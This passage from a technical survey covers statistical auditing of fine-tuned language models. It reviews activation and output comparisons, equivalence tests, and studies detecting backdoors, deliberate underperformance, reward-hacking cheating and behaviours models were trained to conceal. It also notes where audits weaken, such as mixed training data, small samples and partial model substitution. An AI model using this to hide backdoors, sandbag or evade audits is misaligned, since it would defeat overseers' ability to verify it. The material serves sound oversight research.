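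They excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main results for that model, because accepting so much variation would have hidden real faults. They were judging which differences a customer should accept, and an auditor has to make the same judgement before seeing the suspect's score. Even without those runs, pooling reduced sensitivity. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score revealed a slightly wrong sampling temperature when the hardware and software matched, but not after pooling.

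### Control fine-tunes

Repeated runs show whether the weights have changed, which a customer who ordered a fine-tune already knows. To find out whether the drift is unusual, the auditor fine-tunes several copies of the reference model on harmless data and measures the drift of each for comparison. The auditor must also test the behaviour of these controls directly, for example by counting refusals, because training on harmless data can still change it.

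The controls should resemble the suspect in the subject of the training data, the number of examples, the learning rate, the training method and everything else except the behaviour of concern. If the supplier trained for ten times as long as the auditor did, the suspect may drift further than every control for that reason alone. If the supplier won't disclose these details, the auditor has to train controls that cover a wide range of plausible training setups. This widens the range of scores that count as normal, so the audit misses smaller problems.

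### A hypothetical audit

Suppose a supplier has fine-tuned a model on legal documents, and a customer wants to know whether it handles harmful requests as it did before. The auditor makes five control fine-tunes on other legal documents and confirms that each refuses as often as the reference model does. The auditor then runs every model on the same 200 harmful and 200 ordinary requests, takes the activations of one layer, chosen in advance, at the last prompt token, and computes each fine-tuned model's MMD from the reference with a Gaussian kernel. The numbers below are invented.

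| Model | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, largest of three repeated runs | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Control 1 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Control 2 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Control 3 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| Control 4 | 0.057 | 0.066 |
| Control 5 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| Suspect | 0.094 | 0.060 |

Comparing the suspect's scores with the controls' is more informative than comparing them with the numerical noise, because even the controls score at least 20 times the noise. On ordinary requests, the suspect falls within the controls' range, which suggests that its training was about as intensive as theirs. On harmful requests, it scores 47 times the noise and 50% higher than the highest control.

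Five controls are too few for a firm statistical conclusion. If the suspect were just another harmless fine-tune, it would have the highest of the six scores one time in six. It takes at least 19 controls to bring that probability down to 5%. Assuming that the scores of harmless fine-tunes follow a normal distribution can give a smaller probability, but five scores are too few to check that assumption. The controls average 0.052 with a standard deviation of 0.0084, so under that assumption a sixth harmless model would score 0.094 or more about 0.5% of the time.

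The reasonable next step is to find out what changed. If the requests with the most extreme witness function values mostly concern tax evasion, the auditor can ask both models more questions about it and compare the answers. The comparison might show that refusals have become weaker, or only that they are worded more technically.

### Testing many layers

Testing many layers causes false alarms just as trying many kernels does. With 26 independent layers, each tested at the 5% level, at least one would raise a false alarm 74% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.19% per layer. A permutation test needs at least 519 shuffles to reach that level. Gao and colleagues used the same correction for three sets of prompts, testing each at a third of the overall 1% level.

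The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give similar results, as they usually do. A better method is to divide each layer's distance by its typical size under shuffling and use the largest result as the only test statistic. The auditor recomputes this statistic after each shuffle, applying the same relabelling to every layer. Comparing the original value with the shuffled ones then accounts for the dependence between layers.

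Ranking the suspect against control fine-tunes separately at each of 26 layers, with a Bonferroni correction, would take 519 controls to reach the 5% level. The auditor needs only 19 if they divide each layer's scores by the median of all models at that layer, including the suspect, and then rank the models by their largest result. If the audit also uses other measures, token positions or groups of inputs, the auditor should include those results when finding each model's largest, or count them in the Bonferroni correction.

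### Model Equality Testing

The same statistics work on a model's answers when the auditor has no access to activations. Gao and colleagues designed their test for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises. The customer sends the same prompts to the company and to a trusted copy, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

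$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

A pair of answers to different prompts scores zero. The resulting MMD compares how often each token occurs at each position but not which tokens occur together, much as comparing mean activations leaves out correlations.

In simulations with 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarking and weights stored with fewer bits, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Power varied widely between models. The test detected 8-bit weights every time for Llama-3 70B, 79% of the time for Llama-3 8B, and 8% of the time for Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate.

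It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. A test this sensitive would often flag a harmless fine-tune, so an auditor needs controls for output distances as well as activation distances.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model, so that a service would not be flagged just for running at 16-bit precision. They flagged eleven. For one of them, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, the distance from the original was 0.03, about as large as the distance between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its answers were also less varied than the original's, which could be due to different sampling settings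 or different weights.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the test much less reliable. With smaller models and 8-bit weights, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. This matches Gao and colleagues' result for Llama-3.1 8B but not their result for Llama-3 8B. For larger models, Cai and colleagues simulated a company that sends only some requests to a cheaper version. When the cheaper version answered 20% of requests, power fell to about the false-alarm rate. The squared MMD is proportional to the square of the fraction replaced, so at 20% it is only 4% of what it would be if every request were replaced.

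Cai and colleagues also warn that two deployments of the same model can differ widely because they run different software. They give Together.ai as an example and cite Gao and colleagues, but all four of Together's services passed that paper's test. (Gao and colleagues disclose that one of them co-founded Together.) Another experiment by Cai and colleagues supports the warning better. They asked two models 100 questions with all randomness in sampling turned off, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the copies the researchers ran themselves.

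### Outputs and activations compared

In DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues tested a token score and an activation score on the same faults, so the two can be compared directly. The token score compares each returned token with the reference model's choice under the same random seed. The activation score projects both models' activations onto a few random directions and takes the distance between the projections, so it is a paired measure. The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, using only thresholds with under 1% false alarms. On its scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

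| Fault | Token score | Activation score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.98 with 300 tokens | 0.99 with 2 tokens |
| Attention's stored results kept in 8 bits | 0.93 with 3,000 tokens | 0.93 with 8 tokens |
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 with 100 tokens | 0.51 with 16 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 with 10,000 tokens | 0.51 with 16 tokens |

Comparing activations reveals changed computation far sooner than comparing output tokens. Minor faults often leave more than 95% of tokens unchanged, and an unchanged token gives no evidence of a fault, even though the activations behind it may differ. An activation test can therefore detect drift that hasn't yet changed any answer.

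The activation score is no better than chance on the last two faults, because sampling happens after the model has computed its activations. The token score also missed the higher temperature here, but a simpler output measure, the average log-probability of the returned tokens, detected it. Output tests also cover whatever surrounds the model in use, such as a system prompt or a filter that blocks some answers. An auditor who runs the supplier's weights on a private machine tests none of this. Activations provided by the supplier do not prove where the text came from, since the supplier can write an answer by other means and then run it through the correct model.

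## What has been detected after fine-tuning: drift, content and style

Much of the evidence on how fine-tuning changes a language model's activations comes from paired differences and mean activations rather than Gram distances or MMD. Results about means apply directly when comparing distributions, while those about individual prompts apply less well.

### Where the activations move

Where drift appears depends largely on the inputs. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version by counting the nearest neighbours shared between the two models' activations. The models agreed closely on web text but diverged in the late layers on instructions. Rotating or rescaling all of one model's activations would not change which neighbours are shared, so the two activation distributions could still be far apart on web text.

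The paired differences Chopra measured in his four fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B grew with depth on every task. The table shows the length of the difference as a percentage of the activation's length, estimated from his average cosine similarities. It also shows the share of the variance in the differences that lies along their strongest direction.

| Training task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | Strongest direction, layer 7 | Strongest direction, layer 22 |
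|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 9% | 13% | 28% | 79% | 33% |
| School mathematics | 9% | 12% | 25% | 68% | 17% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 6% | 9% | 20% | 89% | 20% |
| Calling software tools | 4% | 10% | 22% | 75% | 18% |

Chopra found the strongest direction by stacking the differences from all tokens, subtracting their mean and applying a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions ordered by strength. The changes were small and mostly along one direction at layer 7, but larger and spread over many directions at layer 22. Because he subtracted the mean, the strongest direction shows how the change varies from token to token and excludes any shift common to all tokens. The concentration at layer 7 may arise because his matrix includes the first token, where a small relative change in the massive activation could account for much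 of the variance.

Chopra concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts features mainly in early layers. He counts 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But his procedure lists ten features for every direction that disrupts unusually many, so the counts only reflect that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. For the safety task too, the drift itself was more than three times as large at layer 22 as at layer 7.

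*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured how far the mean activation shifted in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after training them on mathematics problems with four methods, including its own. That method penalises changes along the strongest directions of each weight matrix, and in two-dimensional plots its mean activations stayed among the closest to the original model's. Dynamic fine-tuning, which scales each token's influence by the probability the model already gives it, often moved the mean furthest. The plots can hide drift in other directions. The drift also did not match the loss of general ability, since on Qwen2.5-3B dynamic fine-tuning lowered the average score on other benchmarks by 3.5 points and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 6.2.

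### Directions linked to behaviour

An auditor can also measure drift only along directions known to matter. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, did this with four models they trained on mathematics or programming. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in which a program checks answers and rewards correct ones.

They chose seven concepts, including refusal, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each one, they ran examples with and without the behaviour and averaged the activations of each group at the last input token. They then compared the distance between the two averages before and after training:

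$$\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{with}}-\mu_{\text{without}} \rVert_{\text{ft}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{with}}-\mu_{\text{without}} \rVert_{\text{ref}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the groups have moved closer together. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the ratio for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, while the ratios for stereotyping and coordination with other AI systems stayed comparatively stable. Reinforcement learning left most ratios near 1. A penalty for departing from the original model's outputs also helped keep ratios closer to 1. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the refusal ratio was 0.87 with a weak penalty and 0.92 with a stronger one.

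Behaviour followed a similar pattern. Across 15 aspects of behaviour in four models, supervised fine-tuning changed scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.5. Supervised fine-tuning improved scores about as often as it worsened them.

Each distance in the ratio is measured within one model, so the two models need not share coordinates. But the ratio does not detect a shift that moves both groups together. It would fall to 0.9 if every activation shrank by 10%, even though the groups would be as easy to tell apart as before.

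Changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value. The correlation was positive for refusal (+0.81) but negative for power-seeking (−0.95) and sycophancy (−0.78). An auditor who sees the ratio change therefore cannot tell whether the behaviour became more or less common without first calibrating that concept on models with known behaviour. The confidence intervals may be too narrow because the data points were training checkpoints, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. In some runs, behaviour partly recovered late in training while the activations kept moving away from the original.

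### The Activation Difference Lens

The studies above all began with a known training task or a chosen concept. The Activation Difference Lens, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces, starts with neither and tries to read the subject of the fine-tuning from the mean difference itself. The paper tests it on 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

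- Twenty learned a false fact from synthetic documents, for example about how to bake cakes.
- Six learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also made them misbehave on other subjects.
- Six learned a guessing game in which they hide a word and give hints.
- One learned to love cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences.

The lens starts from the five middle-layer average vectors described earlier, one for each of the first five token positions across 10,000 unrelated web texts. The length of each vector is the mean distance at that position.

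Two existing techniques turn such a vector into words. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and linear map to the vector, as if it were an activation at the end of the model, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope uses a short prompt that repeats each of several words, so that the natural next step is to repeat the last item. It inserts a scaled copy of the vector at the last token and records what the model predicts next. Patchscope gave better results. At whichever position worked best, a language model judged between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top twenty tokens relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and type of training. For the model trained on number sequences, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

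The auditor can also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations at every token as it writes. The paper uses the largest multiple that still gives coherent text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model trained on risky financial advice gave advice on high-growth stocks. Steered answers resembled the training data much more closely than unsteered answers did.

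The paper tested whether this information is useful by giving it to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning had taught the model. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Other agents saw only ordinary answers. A second language model graded each conclusion from 1 to 5, where a 2 required identifying the broad subject and a 4 required specific details.

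| Information | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent recovered specific details for only 30% of the models. The abstract's claim that it was "over 30 times better" compares this with 1% for the other agents, so a few more successes by them would greatly reduce the ratio. The agent's advantage in identifying the broad subject is more reliable. With no prompts allowed, it noticed harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six models trained on bad advice.

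The signal appears on unrelated texts because the fine-tuned model adds much the same vector whatever the input. The paper attributes this to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time. The paper tests this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned activation's component along the mean difference with the reference model's component. Performance on the training data fell in all three models tested. On ordinary web text, it improved for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected from overfitting, but not for Gemma 3 1B.

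CORAL ignores a constant vector, so an auditor who reported only a covariance distance would discard the clearest signal in these models.

### How other training data hides the signal

The constant vector mostly disappears when the training data are less uniform. In tests on three small models, ordinary web text was mixed with the 40,000 synthetic documents used for fine-tuning. Even one web text for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. With twice as much web text as documents, steered answers were barely more related to the false facts than ordinary answers were.

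The models still learned the false facts in many of these cases. The signal disappeared in Llama 3.2 1B at one web text per ten documents, but that model also learned the facts less well. The signal also faded in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, where learning suffered much less. A weak mean difference on unrelated texts is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning taught a model nothing new.

The type of fine-tuning matters for the same reason. Training for general conversation, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace, and training on a broader professional domain left a partial one. But a narrow fine-tune was still readable when it followed a broad one. When the paper compared the fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, so that the difference also included all the chat training, the agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

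The method suits an auditor who suspects a narrow fine-tune but does not know its subject. It is less suited to a customer whose supplier trained on a varied mixture, which is probably the more common case in commercial use.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A hidden behaviour that appears only on certain prompts may not change the average over unrelated texts at all. Haselhorst and colleagues look for such behaviour one prompt at a time. As described earlier, they train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. They then rank other prompts by the remaining difference between the two models' activations.

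The training step removes much of the ordinary drift. Without it, an auditor who subtracted the original reference from the suspect would see the effects of all the suspect's fine-tuning, wanted and unwanted. After matching, the two models agree on ordinary prompts, and the remaining difference is largest where the suspect behaves in ways those prompts did not reveal. The auditor doesn't need the suspect's exact parent, because the training can also compensate for differences between related models.

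Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on 12 suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. A language model, given no information about the hidden behaviours, wrote the prompts to cover ordinary user requests, and the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They took activations at the last prompt token, before the suspect generated any text.

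They then ranked the groups and scored the ranking with normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives most credit for relevant groups near the top and equals 1 for the ideal order. The table gives results for the cosine-distance version of the method. The last column shows how many standard deviations prompts that trigger the behaviour lay above a separate harmless group.

| Hidden behaviour | Suspects | Ranking score | Score of a random order | Distance on trigger prompts |
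|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors from Haselhorst and colleagues | 4 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 7 to 204 |
| Backdoors from other researchers | 4 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 | 15 to 205 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics | 2 | 0.22 and 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.9 and 5.0 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| Cheating on automatically graded tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 |

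The distances on trigger prompts show that the suspects process these prompts in an unusual way, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure them. The ranking score is closer to what an audit would achieve, and it depends on prompts near the trigger standing out too. In one suspect, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely discussed Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, which would quickly lead an auditor to the subject.

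Prompts related to the Harry Potter backdoor entered the top 5% within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably.

The method was weakest on censorship. For DeepSeek-7B, politically sensitive prompts about China scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and the ten highest-ranked groups contained nothing relevant. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same prompts scored 5.0. Neither result can show that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose, because the method compares a base model with its instruction-tuned version, and that training could have had many other effects.

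Arbitrary triggers are difficult for another reason. If a backdoor responds only to a meaningless string, no ordinary prompt resembles the trigger. Two of the outside suspects had such triggers, yet their rankings scored about 0.80 and 0.85. Harmful requests in general ranked high for them, even without the string. As a stress test, Haselhorst and colleagues compared these suspects with a model from the same family that was not their parent. Two such models often differ in how they refuse, and these ordinary differences may explain some of the apparent success.

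The perfect score for cheating on graded tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one of the 518 groups was relevant and the researchers themselves had placed it close to the behaviour. Almost all of the suspect's later training also concerned graded tasks, so the method may have detected that training rather than the cheating. Even for a harmless model, about 26 of the 518 groups will rank in the top 5%, so an auditor has to read the prompts and test the suspect's answers before drawing a conclusion.

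### Reading weights and outputs instead

An auditor can compare weights without running any inputs, while comparing activations requires suitable ones. *Watch the Weights* subtracts the reference model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and applies a singular value decomposition to the difference. The paper finds that the strongest directions correspond to newly learned behaviours. A monitor can then check whether activations on a new prompt align unusually well with one of these directions, without knowing a backdoor's trigger in advance. At its best, this stopped every backdoor attack while wrongly flagging fewer than 1.2% of harmless prompts. In commercial instruction-tuned models, the method also revealed a training focus on subjects such as marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

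A later test of the same decomposition gave much worse results. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used it to classify whole models as harmful or harmless. The models were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a small addition to some weight matrices. For detecting backdoors, the average area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, was 0.456. Chance would give 0.5. The two results are compatible because *Watch the Weights* used the directions to flag individual prompts rather than to classify whole models. A direction can be useful for monitoring prompts even if its strength is a poor indicator of whether a fine-tune was harmful.

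The type of training affects the results of both weight comparisons and the Activation Difference Lens. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and trained them not to admit it when asked. Agents with various auditing tools found the behaviour more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on example conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* kept only the strongest direction of each weight difference and reported large improvements on the models trained on documents, but results near the baseline on those trained on conversations. Since 20 of the 33 models used to test the Activation Difference Lens were also trained on synthetic documents, its success rate probably overstates how well it would work on other fine-tunes.

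The same paper tests a method that needs only the models' outputs. It amplifies the difference between two models' next-token scores, which can bring out words the fine-tuned model would otherwise rarely produce. Its results matched those obtained from weights. The method also worked without the original model, when the reference was a model prompted to be safe.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026) also compares next-token scores. It runs both models on unrelated texts, finds the tokens whose scores rose or fell most in each context, and combines the results into a list that describes the fine-tuning. It can combine them by counting how often each token appears among the largest changes, or by using a matrix factorisation that can separate several training goals into different groups of tokens.

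According to the abstract of *Diff Mining*, the method significantly outperforms state-of-the-art comparison methods at finding relevant tokens and helping an agent identify the subject. Minder and his colleague Clément Dumas also worked on the Activation Difference Lens, so they were familiar with the earlier approach. Without targeted questions, though, the method found only a little more than a third of the biases deliberately added to models.

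One plausible reason for the advantage is that next-token scores are already attached to readable tokens, while a middle-layer activation has to be translated into words. Averaging activations over thousands of texts can also blur changes that point in different directions. Comparing outputs also works when a company offers token scores but keeps its activations private. However, Karvonen and colleagues' experiments showed that a change in computation can take thousands of tokens to show up in the output, which limits this method.

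Activations may still be the better source for finding which abilities fine-tuning has damaged. In *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues expressed the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version in sparse features and compared them on general text. They used the differences to predict side effects, such as worse performance in chemistry after training that removed knowledge of biology. Their best reported accuracy across five models was 95%.

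### Do Gram matrices show style?

Image style transfer uses Gram matrices to compare style and position-by-position differences to compare content. This suggests that, in an audit, a Gram distance could detect a change in how a model writes, and a paired difference could detect a change in what it writes about. None of the studies above uses Gram matrices or tests this idea on a language model.

There are reasons to doubt that this would hold for text. A Gram matrix of an image discards the positions of features, and so loses most of what makes an object such as a face recognisable. But one can usually guess the subject of a document from its words in any order. A Gram matrix over tokens discards the order but keeps a summary of which features occur and which occur together, so it may keep much of the information about the subject.

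The comparison has also changed, from two images in one network to two networks given the same texts. If both models receive the same formal legal document, the input's style is identical, so any difference between their Gram matrices reflects how the models process it. That difference may not indicate anything about the style in which the fine-tuned model would write.

The available evidence suggests that paired differences reflect both style and content. Steering with the mean difference produced text that resembled the training data in both format and subject. For example, steering the model trained on false facts about cakes turned its answers into recipes and technical baking instructions. Chopra classified the ten features that fine-tuning for logical inference had disrupted at layer 7 and found that six concerned conversational manner or formatting, though a proportion based on only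 ten features is very rough.

The Harry Potter backdoor offers a more direct comparison, because its trigger combined a subject with a manner of speaking. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the two parts separately:

| Prompts | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, without obsession | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Obsession with another fictional series | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The values are standard deviations above the average group. Both parts raised the paired difference, so subject alone did not determine it. The subject had the larger effect by cosine distance, but the two effects were nearly equal by Euclidean distance. Each row uses ten prompts and one backdoored model, and obsession with a fictional series is itself partly a subject. The result casts doubt on a strict division between content and style, but it does not show whether a Gram distance would do better.

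### A two-by-two experiment

A direct test would vary subject and register (the manner of writing, such as formal or plain) separately. An auditor could start without any fine-tuning by writing 200 short texts on everyday matters and 200 on law, rewriting each in the other register, and running all 800 through one model. They would then compute each text's Gram matrix and find the text with the most similar matrix, excluding the other version of the same text. If Gram matrices mainly reflect style, the closest match should usually share the register and often differ in subject. If it usually shares the subject, the analogy with images already looks weak.

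The second stage tests drift between models. The auditor fine-tunes copies of one reference model on four sets of questions and answers:

1. Everyday questions with plain answers.
2. Legal questions with plain answers.
3. The same everyday questions with formal answers.
4. The same legal questions with formal answers.

The formal answers should contain the same facts as the plain ones, and all four sets should have the same number of examples, of similar length. The auditor trains five copies on each set, with different random seeds, for 20 models in all. The auditor then runs every model on the same new texts, which cover both subjects and both registers, and computes an unsquared Gram distance and the average length of the paired difference from the reference, at layers chosen in advance. Massive coordinates need separate treatment in both measures.

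The two measures have different units, so the auditor divides each by its average for the first set. These results are invented:

| Training data | Gram distance | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday, plain | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Legal, plain | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Everyday, formal | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Legal, formal | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The effect of register is the average increase from plain to formal, which is $(0.5+0.5)/2 = 0.5$ for the Gram distance and $(0.4+0.4)/2 = 0.4$ for the paired difference. The effect of subject is the average increase from everyday to legal, which is 0.6 for the Gram distance and 0.9 for the paired difference.

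In these numbers, the Gram distance and the paired difference both respond to changes in subject and in register, so the Gram distance does not isolate register and the paired difference does not isolate subject. The Gram distance is relatively more sensitive to register, since its register effect is 83% of its subject effect, compared with 44% for the paired difference. A result like this would support using the two measures together, but an auditor still could not conclude from a large Gram distance that the style had changed.

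Comparing 0.5 with 0.6 within one measure means little, because making the answers more formal would probably increase the register effect. Comparing the two measures is fairer, because both use the same models and texts.

The unit in a significance test is the fine-tuned model, not the text. The auditor shuffles the labels "plain" and "formal" among the ten models of each subject and recomputes the difference between the two percentages each time. Ten models can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the two subjects together allow 63,504 labelings, which is ample for a permutation test.

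Testing only one subject and one register would be inconclusive. Formal answers also use rarer words and longer sentences, so an apparent effect of formality could come from those differences. Repeating the experiment with medicine or cooking, and with a humorous or archaic register, would show whether the pattern depends on the particular subject and register.

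## What a statistical guarantee can and cannot say

An ordinary two-sample test limits only the rate of false positives. If the two models' activation distributions are identical, a test at the 5% level gives a significant result at most 5% of the time. It sets no limit on how often a real difference goes undetected, so an auditor who finds no significant difference cannot conclude that fine-tuning left the model unchanged.

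### Why a small sample passes

Suppose a feature has standard deviation 1 in both models, and fine-tuning shifts its mean by 0.5. If each model runs on a separate set of 10 texts, a standard test of the two means detects the shift only 20% of the time. The fine-tuned model passes the other 80% of the time, and a supplier can make passing more likely by asking for an audit with fewer texts.

A very large sample causes the opposite problem, because even negligible drift becomes statistically significant. With 20,000 texts per model, the same test detects a shift of 0.05 more than 99% of the time.

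An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses by assuming that the models differ by at least a stated tolerance. It declares them equivalent only if the data contradict that assumption. The 5% significance level then limits how often the test wrongly declares equivalence. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, trace the idea to drug trials, where researchers needed to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an expensive one.

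The usual equivalence test for a single mean consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction of shift. With a tolerance of 0.2, the auditor declares equivalence if a 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The table compares this procedure with the ordinary test.

| True shift | Texts per model | Ordinary test finds a difference | Equivalence test declares a shift below 0.2 |
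|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20% | never |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | almost always | almost never |
| 0 | 10 | 5% | never |
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 20,000 | over 99% | almost always |

With 10 texts, the confidence interval is 1.5 wide and cannot fit inside the tolerance, so even an unchanged model fails. A small sample now counts against the supplier, who must provide enough data to show that the model is close to its parent.

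### An equivalence test for MMD

Liu and Gandy extend this reasoning from single means to whole distributions. Their null hypothesis is that the MMD is at least the tolerance $\theta$, and they give two ways to test it.

The first assumes that the estimated squared MMD is approximately normally distributed. With $N$ activations in total and an estimated standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, it declares equivalence at the 5% level if

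$$\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\bigl(\text{MMD}_b^2-\theta^2\bigr)}{\hat\sigma} < -1.645$$

The second uses the triangle inequality. The true distance between the models is at most the measured distance, plus the distance from each sample to the distribution it came from. The auditor cannot observe these last two distances, but can imitate them by resampling each model's activations with replacement many times. If $\eta_{0.95}$ is the 95th percentile of their sum, the test declares equivalence when

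$$\text{MMD}_b + \eta_{0.95} < \theta$$

The normal version is more powerful but less reliable. The estimated squared MMD is roughly normal when the distributions clearly differ, but follows a different, skewed distribution when they are equal. At a small tolerance, the test operates near equality, where the normal approximation is poor. Liu and Gandy found that the normal version then declared equivalence too often, both for one-dimensional normal distributions with different means and for handwritten digits, where they compared images of the digit 1 with a mixture of 1s and 3s. They attribute the second failure to the 784 pixels per image. The normal version is a poor choice for an audit, which would combine a small tolerance with even more features.

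The resampling version controlled its error rate in these experiments, but each experiment had only 100 repetitions, and 5 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The proofs for both versions also concern very large samples. For any fixed pair of distributions, the error rate eventually falls to 5% or less as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for every pair.

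### Choosing the tolerance

Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest tolerance at which the test has a desired power. To declare equivalence at least 80% of the time when the true distance is at most $\theta'$, the auditor sets

$$\theta = \theta' + \eta_{0.95} + \eta_{0.80}$$

With $\theta'=0$, the tolerance is entirely sampling error. For 200 texts per model, 1,152 independent features and a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth, it is about 0.18. Fine-tuning could shift more than 100 of the features by a full standard deviation without exceeding it. Using four times as many texts would halve the tolerance. The formula therefore sets the tolerance by what the sample can support, which may allow far more drift than an auditor would accept.

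It also gives a larger tolerance than the sample requires. In the MMD experiments, the test accepted identical distributions as equivalent almost every time, although the target rate was 80%. Liu and Gandy attribute this to their derivation, which applies the triangle inequality twice. They leave open how to interpret the tolerance, and point out that drug trials often have explicit biological criteria for it.

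Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, take the tolerance from a pair of distributions that the user already considers acceptably close. For an audit, the pair could come from the reference model and a control fine-tune. If no such pair exists, they suggest adding noise to one distribution and setting the tolerance from the largest amount that still seems negligible. Either method gives the tolerance a practical meaning, but it still depends on the user's judgement about that pair. The test also treats the estimated tolerance as exact.

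They also modify the distance. Two pairs of distributions can have the same MMD but be unequally easy to tell apart, because a given distance stands out more between tightly concentrated distributions than between diffuse ones. Their norm-adaptive MMD takes this into account. For a Gaussian kernel it is

$$\text{NAMMD} = \frac{\text{MMD}^2}{4-\lVert\bar\varphi_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2-\lVert\bar\varphi_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2}$$

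A concentrated distribution has a longer mean embedding $\bar\varphi$, which makes the denominator smaller and the distance larger. Average power on five data sets rose modestly, by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points depending on the tolerance.

### A closeness test is not an equivalence test

Zhou and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the distance is at most the tolerance $\varepsilon$. They report a violation if the estimate exceeds $\varepsilon$ by more than 1.645 standard errors. They can't set this threshold by shuffling labels, because two distributions within the tolerance may still differ, and then their labels aren't interchangeable.

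This test avoids flagging trivial differences, but a pass again means only that no violation was found. Zhou and colleagues recommend reading a pass as "within tolerance", which is too strong. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.01. A model fails only if its measured distance is above 0.066, so a model measured at 0.06 passes even though the best estimate puts it outside the tolerance. An equivalence test based on the same normal approximation would require a measured distance below 0.034. Liu and Gandy note that, in general, a test whose null hypothesis is closeness cannot establish that there is no deviation.

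A test's chance of detecting a violation can depend heavily on the bandwidth. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues drew 150 samples from each of a pair of two-dimensional normal distributions that were further apart than the tolerance. Their test detected the violation 92% of the time at 0.3 times the median bandwidth, 52% at the median bandwidth, and only 8% at twice the median bandwidth. An auditor who chose the last setting would usually have passed a pair that should have failed.

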